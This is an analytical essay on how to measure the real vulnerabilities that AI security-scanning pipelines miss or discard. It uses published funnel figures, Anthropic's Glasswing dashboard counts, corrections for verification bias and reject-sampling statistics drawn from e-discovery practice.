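The losses depended heavily on the type of flaw. The agent dismissed about 1% of SQL injections but 77% of weak-cryptography flaws and 84.5% of weak-hashing flaws. It sometimes treated weak cryptography and hashing as bad practice rather than exploitable vulnerabilities, so part of the loss is a disagreement about what counts as a vulnerability. Sun and colleagues found the reverse for SQL injection. Xiong and Zhang's agent could read the source code and trace where the input went, while GLM-4 had only the website's response. A recall figure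 for one type of flaw may not carry over to a verifier that sees different evidence.

Moutesidis (2026), in *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes*, tested removing a verification stage from an AI agent that attacks websites. The agent ran ten times with the stage and ten times without it on Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure online store. Median precision was 47.1% with verification and 35.3% without. In a follow-up on two training applications, another AI model judged every candidate finding without knowing which ones the pipeline had rejected. By its verdicts, the full pipeline had rejected 5 of 81 real findings.

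That is a conditional recall of 93.8%, but the sample is small enough that the true figure could be as low as 87.5%, and human experts had not yet done the planned check. One of the losses came from a rule that the verifier must quote certain text as evidence. The agent had taken over an account, but software that hides credentials had masked that text.

Most of the misses evidently occurred before the verification filter. In the follow-up, the median run on Juice Shop reported only about 16% of a list of 19 known flaws, with or without verification. The list is incomplete, so this figure is a rough guide to recall.

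Some filters appear to lose no real vulnerabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) describes EVIDENT, which combines a language model with a conventional program analyzer. With its main model, EVIDENT removed 102 of 160 false alarms and kept all 40 confirmed bugs. Forty bugs are too few to rule out a modest loss, since a filter that discards 7% of real bugs would still have about a 5% chance of keeping all 40.

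### Published funnels with unmeasured losses

Most published pipelines report how many candidates they rejected without finding out how many of those were real. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a month-long search of seven targets, including security libraries and compilers. AI agents proposed about 171 candidates, and other agents then tried to disprove them. The first stage rejected about 63% of the candidates and the second about 42% of the rest, leaving about 36.

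These percentages are approximate because Agarwal assigned the rejections to stages afterward and combined campaigns in which new candidates arrived in several waves. Applying them in order leaves about 37 candidates after the second stage, yet a later check by a different company's model rejected about five on its own.

Agarwal states that the method does not measure recall, and reports no systematic re-examination of the roughly 135 rejected candidates. At least one rejection was wrong. The agents had unanimously dismissed an overflow in the color-management library lcms2 (later assigned CVE-2026-41254) because triggering it seemed to require 174 megabytes of data. Another agent, told to look for a more practical attack, later triggered it with 4.8 kilobytes.

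One rescue does not show how common such errors were, and the published funnel is consistent with very different error rates. Suppose all 36 survivors are real. If 5% of the rejects were also real, the filters kept about 84% of the real vulnerabilities they received. If 20% of the rejects were real, the filters kept about 57%.

Cloudflare's larger pipeline has the same gap. Jones and colleagues report 20,799 raw candidates, about 12,057 of which passed validation. After adding findings from another system, merging duplicates and setting aside those that were low-risk or filed against the wrong code, they had 7,245 for engineers to fix. Over time, the share of candidates rejected at validation fell from 40% to 11%. They attribute this to giving the search agents better context, which is plausible, but a more lenient validator would also reject fewer candidates. Either way, the drop doesn't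 show whether the pipeline now misses fewer vulnerabilities.

### Whether false alarms or misses cost more

TitanCA's developers chose to favor precision. Their first attempt, a single model, had reasonable recall but produced more false alarms than they could manage. Zhang and colleagues argue that developers who receive too many false warnings start to ignore the tool. If so, extra recall helps little, because nobody acts on the additional findings. By March 2026 the pipeline had found 203 vulnerabilities that maintainers confirmed and fixed, but the article gives no end-to-end recall. It does report that tuning the filter module reduced its false positive rate from 28% to 20% while keeping its recall above 77%.

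The team judges its system by a score called F0.3, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F0.3 = 1.09 × P × R ÷ (0.09 × P + R)

Zhang and colleagues describe this as giving precision three times the weight of recall. The formula squares the 0.3, so it can favor precision more strongly than that description suggests. In the invented pipeline, the fourth stage removes 4 false findings and 14 real ones, yet F0.3 rises slightly, from 0.864 to 0.867, so a team that optimizes for F0.3 would keep the stage. The more common F1 score, which treats precision and recall equally, falls from 0.583 to 0.519.

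Rajan (2026) takes the opposite view in *MultiVer*, arguing that a missed vulnerability may lead to a breach, while a false alarm only takes up an engineer's time. MultiVer has four AI agents examine each piece of code. Its "union" rule flags the code if either the security agent or the correctness agent raises a warning. The alternative is a weighted vote of all four agents.

| Voting rule | Vulnerable samples flagged | Fixed samples wrongly flagged |
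|---|---|---|
| Union | 82.7% | 85.0% |
| Weighted | 37.7% | 35.3% |

These figures come from 100 vulnerable Python samples and 102 in which developers had fixed the flaw. Rajan's breakdown of the errors under the union rule lists 18 missed vulnerabilities and 86 fixed samples wrongly flagged, so the rule flagged fixed code slightly more often than vulnerable code. MultiVer's precision was 48.8%, whereas flagging all 202 samples would have caught every vulnerability with a precision of 49.5%. The weighted vote did only slightly better than chance. Changing the voting rule mostly changed how often the system raised an alarm and did little to help it tell vulnerable code from fixed code. The test was hard because a fix may alter only a single line, and the system might do better on ordinary safe code. Still, the result is weak support for accepting more false alarms, because here the extra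 alarms gave almost no information about which samples were vulnerable.

How much harm a false alarm does also depends on who has to deal with it. Rajan has in mind a team auditing its own most valuable code, not volunteers handling reports sent to them. Agarwal notes that curl closed its bug bounty after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. A report of a real vulnerability may go unread among so many false ones, so false alarms can themselves cause misses. This argument is weaker for a source as accurate as the November scan of curl, in which 91% of the reports identified a real problem.

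To judge whether a filter is worthwhile, a team can divide the number of real flaws the filter loses by the number of false findings it removes. This ratio is the break-even point. If it is 2, for example, the filter is worthwhile only if one false finding is worse than missing two real flaws.

| Filter | False findings removed | Real flaws lost | Real flaws lost per false finding removed |
|---|---|---|---|
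| Invented fourth stage | 4 | 14 | 3.5 |
| GLM-4 after Burp, detailed prompt | 10 | 16 | 1.6 |
| Verification for the website-attacking agent | 14 | 5 | 0.36 |
| Best agent on OWASP's benchmark | about 1,220 | 314 | 0.26 |
| EVIDENT with its main model | 102 | 0 | 0 |

By this measure, the first two filters are hard to justify unless false alarms do a lot of harm. The others could be reasonable even if a miss does more harm than a false alarm. The ratios also depend on the mix of candidates. About half of the cases in OWASP's benchmark are real vulnerabilities, while a pipeline that over-reports may produce ten false candidates for each real one. With that mix and the same error rates, the best agent would lose about 0.02 real vulnerabilities for each false candidate it removed, but it would still discard 22% of the real vulnerabilities it received.

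A pipeline can keep the findings that its filter rejects. Xiong and Zhang advise against letting their agents suppress alerts automatically, and recommend using the agents' verdicts to support human decisions. A team could send maintainers the findings most likely to be real first and keep the rest in a lower-priority queue, particularly for types of flaw that its filter handles badly. Maintainers would then see few false alarms, and the team could still recover any real vulnerabilities the filter had rejected.

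## Judging a total when only some candidates were reviewed

Findings in a lower-priority queue have no verdict yet, and neither do most candidates in a large AI pipeline. Unlike rejected candidates, they could still be judged real or false. Counting the whole backlog as false will therefore make the total too low, and counting it all as real will almost certainly make it too high. Anthropic's published figures are detailed enough to show how far apart the two totals can be.

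### What each dashboard figure supports

Anthropic gave these counts for November 2, 2026.

| Count | What it covers | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 37,966 candidates | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw, before any triage | How much the models proposed |
| 6,376 reviewed | Candidates that outside security firms examined | How far the checking has gone (16.8% of candidates) |
| 6,009 confirmed | Reviewed candidates that the firms judged real | A confirmation share of 94.2% for the reviewed group |
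| 5,087 reported | 1,862 reports that followed a firm's review and 3,225 that did not | How much maintainers received, but not how much of it was right |
| 3,635 acknowledged | Reports that drew a response from a maintainer | That a maintainer replied, but not that they agreed |
| 629 patched | Reports that came before a released fix | That several hundred reports described something maintainers thought worth changing |

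The firms rejected only 367 candidates, but no firm has reviewed another 31,590, or 83% of the total. The 3,225 direct reports come from this unreviewed group, so the maintainers who received them had to check them. The remaining candidates, roughly 28,000, have been neither reviewed by a firm nor reported to maintainers.

Of the 6,009 confirmed findings, 1,862 were reported. Anthropic says that it and the firms have not had the capacity to report many of the bugs they confirmed. Some of the remaining 4,147 may be duplicates or bugs that somebody else had already reported, but the gap is not evidence that they were false.

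Dividing fixes by all findings counts those still waiting to be processed as failures. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity compares 217 fixes with 37,966 findings and calls the result a "staggering failure". The 217 comes from Anthropic's ledger of individual findings, whereas the dashboard counted 629 patches on the same day. The larger problem is the denominator, because maintainers cannot fix a flaw that nobody has reported to them. The fairer comparison is with the 5,087 reports, of which maintainers had patched 629, or 12.4%. This share will probably rise, since many of the reports are recent. Anthropic considers the number of patches a slower but more reliable indicator of impact than the number of confirmed findings.

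The 94.2% confirmation rate also needs care because it reflects changes to earlier results. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), the dashboard showed 5,008 candidates reviewed and 4,576 confirmed on August 26. By November, the number reviewed had risen by 1,368 and the number confirmed by 1,433. The firms cannot have confirmed more new candidates than they reviewed, so some older entries must have changed. The number of reviewed candidates without a confirmation fell from 432 to 367. Firms may have reversed or completed some verdicts, or Anthropic may have removed withdrawn findings from the count.

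The confirmation share rose from 91.4% to 94.2%, but better candidates alone cannot explain the rise. If the firms had confirmed every newly reviewed candidate and nothing else had changed, the share would have reached only 93.2%. A publisher could prevent this confusion by listing rejected, undecided and withdrawn candidates separately at each update.

### The May projection and its bounds

In a May 2026 update on Project Glasswing, its program for using Claude Mythos Preview to secure important software, Anthropic estimated how many serious vulnerabilities its backlog would yield. Mythos had rated 6,202 candidates in open-source projects as high or critical severity. According to Anthropic, reviewers had assessed 1,752 of these, found 1,587 to be real, and kept 1,094 at high or critical. Outside firms did most of the reviews, and Anthropic did a small number itself.

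Of the 1,752 reviewed candidates, 1,094 (62.4%) kept a high or critical rating. Applying that share to all 6,202 candidates gives 3,873, which Anthropic reported as "nearly 3,900". This estimate is correct if the 4,450 unreviewed candidates would keep that rating at the same rate. That would be a safe assumption if reviewers had chosen the 1,752 at random, and the margin of error would then be about 120 either way.

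Without any assumption about the unreviewed candidates, the total could fall within a much wider range. If none of the 4,450 is high or critical, the total is the 1,094 that reviewers have already confirmed. If all of them are, it is 1,094 + 4,450 = 5,544. The projection lies between these worst-case bounds, which run from 18% to 89% of the original 6,202.

A reader who finds both extremes implausible can estimate the total as 1,094 + 4,450*r*, where *r* is the share of the 4,450 that would keep a high or critical rating.

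| Share of unreviewed candidates that would keep the rating | Total high or critical |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1,094 |
| 30% | 2,429 |
| 50% | 3,319 |
| 62.4% | 3,873 |
| 80% | 4,654 |
| 100% | 5,544 |

Each ten-percentage-point change in *r* changes the total by 445. The case for 3,900 therefore depends on evidence about the unreviewed candidates, however many others have been reviewed. Reviewing a few hundred of the 4,450 at random would give a better estimate of *r* than thousands of further reviews in order of priority.

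The number of serious vulnerabilities among Anthropic's candidates could exceed even 5,544. As of May, Mythos had rated another 16,817 candidates medium or low, and reviewers sometimes raise a rating. The bounds also assume that the reviewers' verdicts are correct, so they cover only the uncertainty from missing reviews.

The same calculation for November gives a range of 6,009 to 37,599 real findings among the 37,966 candidates. Applying the 94.2% rate to all of them would give about 35,800, near the top of the range. The worst-case range is wide mostly because reviewers have checked so little of the backlog.

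### How the reviewed candidates could differ from the rest

According to Help Net Security, Echo, whose severity comparison appeared earlier, cautioned that the first 1,900 candidates reviewed were unlikely to be a random sample. The May figures support this. Mythos had rated 1,752 of those 1,900 high or critical, so only about 150 of the 16,817 candidates with lower ratings had been reviewed. The firms had reviewed 28% of the high and critical candidates and about 1% of the rest.

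Severity could also affect the projection within the more serious group, making it too high if reviewers started with the critical candidates. A critical candidate still counts if reviewers lower its rating by one level, to high, but a high candidate lowered by one level becomes medium and drops out. The 1,752 reviewed candidates would then contain too many of those most likely to survive.

Ease of reproduction could matter just as much. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain that memory errors are particularly easy to verify because the tool AddressSanitizer detects them as the program runs. An earlier Claude model reported 112 such bugs to Firefox, and all of them were real. A flaw in login logic might require a reviewer to build a test installation and work out what the program was supposed to do. A firm with a long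 queue may review the quick cases first, which would leave a backlog with a larger share of candidates that are hard to confirm.

Reviewing easy cases first would probably leave a backlog with a lower confirmation rate, but the effect on severity is harder to predict, because a crash can be minor and a logic flaw like the one in Rocket.Chat can be critical. The May projection could therefore be too low.

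The order of the search can also affect which candidates get reviewed. Carlini and colleagues had Claude rank the files in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs, then started with the most promising files. If reviewers take candidates roughly in order of discovery, less promising files will account for a larger share of the backlog than of the reviewed candidates.

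The unreviewed backlog will also contain more candidates from recent models than the reviewed set does. VulnCheck's total grew by 11,813 between September and November, from 26,153, while the number reviewed grew by only 1,368. Newer models may be more accurate, in which case a larger share of the backlog would be real vulnerabilities, but past reviews are weak evidence about models whose findings reviewers had hardly seen.

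Two later batches of AI findings from OSS Scanner, which sends its findings to maintainers without human review, give some idea of how much severity matters. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that penetration testers examined 97 high and critical findings from an early version. They judged 85 suitable for disclosure, 11 real but duplicates of known issues or other findings, and one invalid.

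By contrast, almost all of the 45 reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* were low severity. Four identified no real problem. One of those four had the issue backward, and its proposed change would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

Therefore, 99% of the first batch and 91% of the second described something real. The share that counted as vulnerabilities may have fallen much further, since it was only 11% at curl, though curl's strict standards explain some of that gap. The two batches suggest that the rate of real defects may carry over to unreviewed candidates much better than the rate of serious vulnerabilities.

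They can't settle the matter, because both batches consisted of finished reports, whereas Anthropic counts its 37,966 candidates before any triage. In April, Bruce Schneier and David Lie complained in Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that the public did not know the false-alarm rate of Mythos's unfiltered output. The thousands of reviews since then have not established it. Carlini and colleagues say that another copy of the model checks whether each report is "real and interesting", and that Anthropic triages every bug before sending the most severe ones to human reviewers. The firms may therefore be reviewing candidates that have already passed a filter.

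### Weighting the reviewed candidates by group

A team that knows why its reviewed candidates are unusual can correct for part of the difference. It divides all candidates into strata by features it recorded before the review, such as the model's severity rating, the type of flaw and whether there is a working test. For each stratum, it calculates the share of reviewed candidates that were confirmed and multiplies that share by the total number of candidates in the stratum. It then adds up the results.

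Suppose Mythos had rated 1,200 of the 6,202 candidates critical and 5,002 high. These numbers and the split of reviews below are invented, but the review totals match the published ones.

| Mythos's rating | All candidates | Reviewed | Kept at high or critical | Share kept | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 1,200 | 700 | 595 | 85.0% | 1,020 |
| High | 5,002 | 1,052 | 499 | 47.4% | 2,373 |
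| Both | 6,202 | 1,752 | 1,094 | 62.4% | 3,393 |

The weighted estimate is 3,393, which is 480 below the simple projection. The simple projection gives critical candidates too much influence because they are 40% of the reviewed group but only 19% of all candidates. Anthropic has the real numbers for this table and could publish the weighted estimate alongside the simple one.

The method still needs the weaker assumption that, within each group, the reviewed candidates resemble the unreviewed ones. If the reviewers took the most convincing critical candidates first, weighting by severity would not remove that bias. Using more groups can help, but some will then contain few reviews or none. A group with no reviews has no confirmation share, so the team must either use worst-case bounds or apply another group's share and disclose that it did so.

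The published May figures include few reviews of medium and low candidates. Subtracting the high and critical results from the overall ones suggests that reviewers examined 148 of these candidates and confirmed about 139. These numbers are approximate because Anthropic did a few of the reviews itself. Weighting each group's confirmation rate by its number of candidates gives about 21,400 real findings among the 23,019 candidates, compared with 20,900 when the overall rate of 90.8% is applied to all of them.

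The two totals are close, but about 15,800 of the 21,400 come from applying the results of those 148 reviews to 16,817 candidates, and Anthropic has not published how the 148 were chosen. If the 148 included reports that looked unusually dangerous despite a low rating, they would represent the rest poorly. Weighting shows how much the total depends on these reviews, and reviewing more randomly chosen candidates from that group would reduce that dependence.

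### Why 89% agreement and 62.4% are different measures

In April, before the May projection, Anthropic had published a more favorable figure for Claude's severity ratings. Carlini and colleagues reported that expert contractors agreed exactly with Claude's rating in 89% of 198 manually reviewed reports and were within one level of it in 98%. That is about 176 exact agreements. Schneier on Security mistakenly gives 198, which is the number of reports reviewed.

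The 62.4% from May looks like a collapse, but the two figures measure different things.

| | April 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed group | 198 vulnerability reports | 1,752 candidates that Mythos rated high or critical |
| A success | The reviewer chose exactly the same severity | The finding was real and the reviewer rated it high or critical |
| Critical lowered to high | Failure | Success |
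| High lowered to medium | Failure | Failure |
| Invalid finding | Unclear whether the 198 include any | Failure |

Part of the gap comes from the 165 findings that reviewers did not confirm as valid. Without them, the May figure rises to 1,094 out of 1,587, or 68.9%. The remaining 493 findings were real, but reviewers did not confirm them as high or critical.

The two figures could still be consistent, but only with an unlikely mix of reports. The contractors gave a different rating to about 22 of the 198 reports in April. Even if all 22 were high or critical findings that they reduced to medium or low, the share keeping a high or critical rating would fall to May's 68.9% only if about 71 of the 198 reports had started out high or critical. If more had, that share must have been higher in April than in May. There probably were more, since Anthropic was sending its highest-severity bugs to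 reviewers. The reviewers therefore seem to have disagreed with Claude's severity ratings more often in the larger group, although the true drop in agreement is smaller than the difference between 89% and 62.4%.

The projection depends heavily on which percentage is used. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if the agreement held for the remaining findings, there would be over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more high-severity ones. Applying 89% to the 6,202 candidates in May would have given about 5,520, almost the upper bound. The May projection used a more suitable percentage, one that counted invalid and downgraded findings as losses.

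By November, agreement appeared to have recovered. In the comparison of 1,868 findings described earlier, firms gave exactly the same rating as Claude to 88.0%, and Claude's rating was higher for only 169. But in May, Mythos had rated 493 real findings high or critical that reviewers had rated lower. At least 324 of those must be missing from the November comparison, unless reviewers later raised their ratings.

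The likely reason is that the comparison leaves out many downgraded findings. Anthropic publishes a finding's severity ratings only after reporting it to a maintainer, and it prioritizes reporting critical and high findings. When a firm lowers a finding to medium, the report is more likely to wait, and the disagreement stays out of the published data in the meantime. The size of the comparison is consistent with this, since its 1,868 findings nearly match the 1,862 that Anthropic had reported after a firm's review. The 88.0% therefore reasonably describes the findings that maintainers received, but it probably overstates how often reviewers agree with Claude across everything they examine.

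### Verification bias

Medical researchers have long faced a related problem when evaluating diagnostic tests. Doctors may order a biopsy after a positive scan but rarely after a negative one, because biopsies are expensive and can cause harm. The scan then seems to miss very few cases, because few of the patients it missed get the biopsy that would reveal the mistake. This error, called verification bias, arises when an item's chance of being checked depends on the result of an earlier stage.

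An evaluation of an AI model can have the same bias. Suppose an automated judge screens 1,000 conversations for failures and flags 100. People read all 100 and find 80 real failures. They also read a random sample of 45 of the 900 unflagged conversations and find 2 more.

| Judge's verdict | Conversations | Read by people | Real failures among those read | Estimated real failures in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
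| Flagged | 100 | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Unflagged | 900 | 45 | 2 | 40 |

People read every conversation the judge flagged and only one in twenty of the others. They found 80 failures among the flagged conversations and 2 in the unflagged sample. Each of those 2 represents about twenty failures among all the unflagged conversations, so the estimated total is 80 + 40 = 120, and the judge's corrected recall is 80 out of 120, or 66.7%. A naive calculation would give 80 out of 82, or 97.6%, because it leaves out the estimated failures in conversations nobody read.

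Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published this correction in 1983. In general terms, let *f* be the share of items that the judge flags, *p* the share of flagged items that are real, and *q* the share of unflagged items that are real. Then:

recall = *f* × *p* ÷ (*f* × *p* + (1 − *f*) × *q*)

In the example, this is 0.1 × 0.8 ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.0444), or 66.7% again. The arithmetic is the same as in the weighted projection, with the two groups defined by the judge's verdict.

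Verification bias also makes the judge's false alarm rate look higher than it is. The judge flagged 20 of the 63 harmless conversations that people read, or 32%, but the corrected estimate is 20 of 880, or 2.3%. The judge misses a third of the failures and flags few harmless conversations. An evaluator who didn't correct for the bias would conclude that it catches nearly every failure but raises far too many false alarms.

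The correction assumes that within each group, an item's chance of being checked does not depend on whether it is real. If the readers had picked 45 unflagged conversations that looked suspicious, 2 failures in 45 would probably be too high a rate for the other 855, and the corrected recall would be too low. If they had picked short, simple conversations, the rate could be too low and the corrected recall too high. A team that selects by length or topic can apply the correction within each length or topic group if it recorded how it made the selection.

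The estimate is still imprecise after the bias is removed. With only 2 failures in the sample, the number of failures among the 900 could plausibly be from about 5 to 136, which puts recall between 37% and 94%. The naive 97.6% lies outside this range. If people had read none of the unflagged conversations, the naive recall would be 100% no matter how many failures the judge had missed, and the worst-case bounds would run from 8% to 100%.

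For software, the correction requires a list of everything the first stage could have flagged, such as every function in the code. Anthropic's dashboard has no equivalent of the 900 unflagged conversations, because all 37,966 entries are candidates. Even reviewing all of them would not measure the search's recall. To correct for verification bias in the later stages, a team also needs a random sample of the candidates those stages rejected.

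### When a pipeline supplies its own answer key

Verification bias is complete when a team measures recall against only the findings its own pipeline confirmed. In the hypothetical pipeline with 200 real vulnerabilities, there are 88 such findings. Screening must have proposed all 88 for them to reach the end, so its measured recall is 88 out of 88. It would be the same whether screening had missed 80 real vulnerabilities or 8,000. Verification and the experts also score 100%, although every stage lost real vulnerabilities.

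The list is just as misleading when the team uses it to judge another tool. Suppose a rival pipeline searches the same code and reports 100 findings, of which 95 are real. Only 55 of the real ones are on the first pipeline's list, so the team would count the other 40 as errors, along with the 5 false findings.

| | First pipeline | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Precision against the first pipeline's list | 100% | 55% |
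| Recall against the first pipeline's list | 100% | 62.5% |
| True precision | 95.5% | 95% |
| True recall | 42% | 47.5% |

The rival is almost as precise as the first pipeline and finds more real vulnerabilities, yet it looks much worse on both measures when scored against this answer key. Its measured precision falls as it finds more vulnerabilities that the first pipeline missed. A team that used the key to choose or train a replacement would tend to end up with a tool that misses the same vulnerabilities as the old one. Similarly, a team that tested new automated judges only on failures its old judge had flagged would tend to choose judges that miss the same failures.

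Researchers who evaluate search engines met this problem decades ago. At the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which NIST has run since 1992, the document collections are too large for people to judge every document for every query. The organizers combine the top results from all participating systems into a pool, and assessors judge only the documents in that pool. The usual scoring treats all other documents as irrelevant. A later system may therefore lose credit for finding relevant documents that nobody has judged, because its top results were not added to the pool.

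In 1998, Justin Zobel tested how much this mattered by rescoring each system without the relevant documents that only it had contributed to the pool, as though it had not taken part. Comparisons between systems were fairly reliable, but measured recall was too high because many relevant documents had probably never entered the pool.

This supports pooling, but not scoring a pipeline against its own findings. TREC's comparisons hold up partly because many different systems contribute to each pool, so a typical system's results overlap with those of others. The first pipeline is the only contributor to its list, so Zobel's test would remove every entry and leave nothing to score against.

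The remedy is to have experts review the rival's 45 new findings before scoring either pipeline. Until they do, the rival's precision could be anywhere from 55% to 100%. If the experts accept only the 40 real findings, the combined list has 128 entries. The first pipeline found 88 of them (68.8%) and the rival found 95 (74.2%). This correctly puts the rival ahead, but both figures are far above the true recalls of 42% and 47.5%, because 76 of the 200 real vulnerabilities are on neither pipeline's list.

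## Sampling the rejects to estimate what the filters discarded

In the invented pipeline, verification rejects 870 candidates, including 24 real vulnerabilities, and the experts reject another 42, including 12 real ones. To estimate these losses without rechecking all 912 rejects, the team can examine a random selection of them, called a reject sample, and scale up the result.

### The procedure

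1. Keep every reject, along with the original report, the version of the code, the stage that rejected it and the score it received there. Merge rejects that share a root cause, because a flaw with two entries would have two chances of selection. Remove any that match a confirmed finding, since those flaws are already in the count.
2. Draw a separate random sample from each stage's rejects. A hand-picked set of suspicious rejects may turn up more real flaws, but nobody can scale it up.
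3. Shuffle in some accepted candidates and hide all the earlier verdicts from the reviewers.
4. Examine each candidate with more effort than the original stage spent on it.
5. Divide 1 by each candidate's probability of selection. Each real vulnerability in the sample counts for that many in the total.

Lawyers use the same method to check large document searches, and they take the third step seriously. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, warn that reviewers' judgments shift if they know which group a document came from, and even with the order in which they see the documents. Software findings are harder to disguise, since a confirmed one often comes with a working exploit. Reviewers should therefore get only the original screening report and the code. Withholding the verifier's notes also matters because a false note that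 a safety check exists could mislead reviewers, as it misled the models in Liu and Gao's experiment.

*Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff et al., 2026) suggests a second pass in which reviewers see the earlier verdicts and reconsider any disagreements. This could help with vulnerabilities, because the first verifier may have noticed a protection that the reviewers overlooked. Seeing the earlier verdicts could also pull reviewers back toward them, so the team should log every change, as the article advises.

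The fourth step matters because repeating the original check would repeat its mistakes. In Agarwal's search, for instance, the lcms2 flaw was recovered only because another agent looked for a more practical attack. Reviewers need enough time to build a test installation and try a different route of attack. They will still make some errors, which need a separate correction.

### An estimate from 200 rejects

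Suppose the team examines 200 of the 870 rejects from verification and finds 6 real vulnerabilities. Each reject had a 200 in 870 chance of selection, so each real vulnerability found represents 4.35 among all the rejects. The estimate is 6 × 4.35, or about 26 real vulnerabilities discarded, compared with a true number of 24.

A different sample could easily have contained 3 real flaws or 8, so the estimate needs an interval. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval for the share of real flaws among the rejects is 1.1% to 6.4%, or roughly 10 to 56 of the 870 rejects. If the true share were 1.1%, a sample of 200 would contain 6 or more real flaws only 2.5% of the time. If it were 6.4%, a sample would contain 6 or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

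The common shortcut of adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives 8 to 44, but that upper limit is too low. The exact interval is a little too wide because it treats the 870 as an unlimited supply. Accounting for the 23% that the team has already examined narrows it to 12 to 52.

If the team re-examines the 130 survivors and finds that 96 are real, it can now estimate verification's recall as 96 out of about 122, or 79%, with a range of 63% to 91%. The experts rejected few enough findings, 42, that the team could re-examine them all and recover the 12 real vulnerabilities among them. Together, the two filters kept 84 of the roughly 122 real vulnerabilities they received, or 69%, compared with a true figure of 70%.

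### When the sample finds nothing

Suppose instead that none of the 200 sampled rejects is real. If a share *p* of all the rejects are real, the chance of drawing 200 without finding a real one is (1 − *p*)^200. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.5%, so 13 of the 870 rejects could still be real. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on *p* is about 3/*n* when a sample of *n* contains no real ones. As Ahmadia and colleagues point out, a team that wants to show that at most 1% of its rejects are real must examine about 300 and find none that are.

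Some sources give slightly higher limits. Grossman and Cormack calculate that finding none in 1,600 documents is consistent with a rate of up to 0.23%, compared with 0.19% under the rule of three, because they use the top of a two-sided interval, which reserves half of the 5% for errors in the other direction. Their convention raises the limit in the example from 13 to 16, so a team should state which convention it used.

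The same clean sample is less reassuring when there are more rejects. Cloudflare's validation stage rejected about 8,700 candidates, and even if a sample of 200 contained no real flaws, there could still be as many as about 130 among all the rejects.

### Why rare misses are expensive to measure

The precision of the estimate depends mostly on how many real flaws the sample contains. In the example, reviewers must examine about 36 rejects for each real flaw they find. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the truth over many repeated samples. For a random sample of *n* from *N* rejects, it is:

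standard error = *N* × √[(1 − *n*/*N*) × *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*]

With *N* = 870, *n* = 200 and *p* = 24/870, the standard error is 8.8. Halving it would require examining 474 rejects, more than half of the total.

Scores can reduce the amount of review needed. Suppose verification scored each candidate on how likely it was to be real. The 170 rejects with high scores contain 20 real flaws, and the 700 with low scores contain 4. The team samples 100 from each group, so each sampled high-score reject represents 1.7 rejects and each low-score one represents 7. If the team finds 12 real flaws in the high-score sample and 1 in the low-score sample, it estimates that the rejects contain 12 × 1.7 + 1 × 7, or about 27, real flaws.

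The standard error comes from applying the same formula to each group and combining the results:

- High scores: 170 × √[(1 − 100/170) × 0.1176 × 0.8824/100] = 3.5
- Low scores: 700 × √[(1 − 100/700) × 0.0057 × 0.9943/100] = 4.9
- Both: √(3.5² + 4.9²) = 6.0

A single random sample would need about 341 examinations to do as well, so using the scores saves about 140. The saving depends on how the team divides its effort.

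| How the team chooses 200 rejects | High-score rejects examined | Low-score rejects examined | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random sample of all 870 | about 39 | about 161 | 8.8 |
| In proportion to group size | 39 | 161 | 8.5 |
| Equal split | 100 | 100 | 6.0 |
| Every high-score reject first | 170 | 30 | 9.4 |

Checking all the suspicious rejects first finds the most real flaws, but it gives the worst estimate because it leaves only 30 examinations for the 700 low-score rejects. Each real flaw found in those 30 would add about 23 to the estimated total.

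The standard error is smallest when each group's sample is proportional to *N*√[*p*(1 − *p*)], where *N* is the group's size and *p* is its share of real flaws. That gives 102 high-score rejects and 98 low-score ones, so the equal split is almost ideal. A real team wouldn't know these shares in advance but could estimate them from a small pilot sample.

A poor score can make the estimate less precise. If the 24 real flaws were spread evenly across both groups, the equal split would have a standard error of 10.8, higher than that of a sample drawn without using the scores. The estimate would still be right on average, because the weights correct for the unequal chances of selection.

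A sample can also miss real flaws entirely when there are few of them. In the example, the low-score sample has a 54% chance of containing none of the 4 real flaws in that group. The group's standard error would then be zero, even though the rule of three gives an upper limit of 21 real flaws. The team should report that limit beside the estimate.

### How litigators test what they discarded

In large lawsuits, each side must hand over "responsive" documents, those that match the other side's requests. A company with millions of documents may discard most of them with keyword searches and more with machine-learning software, then have lawyers read the rest. The other side sees only the documents that pass every stage, much as readers of a vulnerability count see only the confirmed findings.

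The simplest check is an elusion test, in which lawyers read a random sample of the discarded documents (the null set) and report the share that are responsive. The Sedona Conference's *TAR Case Law Primer, Second Edition* (2023) describes a 2018 case, *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt*, in which the court required a null-set sample after the defendants refused to check their keyword searches.

In *Deal Genius v. O2COOL*, a ruling published by FindLaw, one party sampled 2,397 of 590,706 discarded documents and found two responsive ones. This elusion rate of 0.08% implies about 490 missed documents, with an exact confidence interval of roughly 60 to 1,780. Samples of about 2,400 are common because standard calculators recommend them for a margin of error of two percentage points. Grossman and Cormack warn that this margin means little for rare items. Here, two percentage points would be nearly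 12,000 documents.

Elusion is also a poor measure of recall. If 1% of a collection is responsive, a review that finds nothing has an elusion rate of only 1%. Ahmadia and colleagues give a less extreme example with 500,000 documents, of which about 10,000 are responsive. The review discards 491,500, and a sample of 1,500 discards contains 10 responsive ones. The elusion rate is 0.67%, but the estimated recall is 67%, with an interval of 41% to 83%. That interval is too narrow because it treats the 10,000 as known, although it was estimated from another sample.

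In the invented pipeline, verification has an elusion rate of 2.8% (24 out of 870), although it discarded 20% of the real vulnerabilities it received. Someone who saw only the elusion rate could easily conclude that the filter was harmless.

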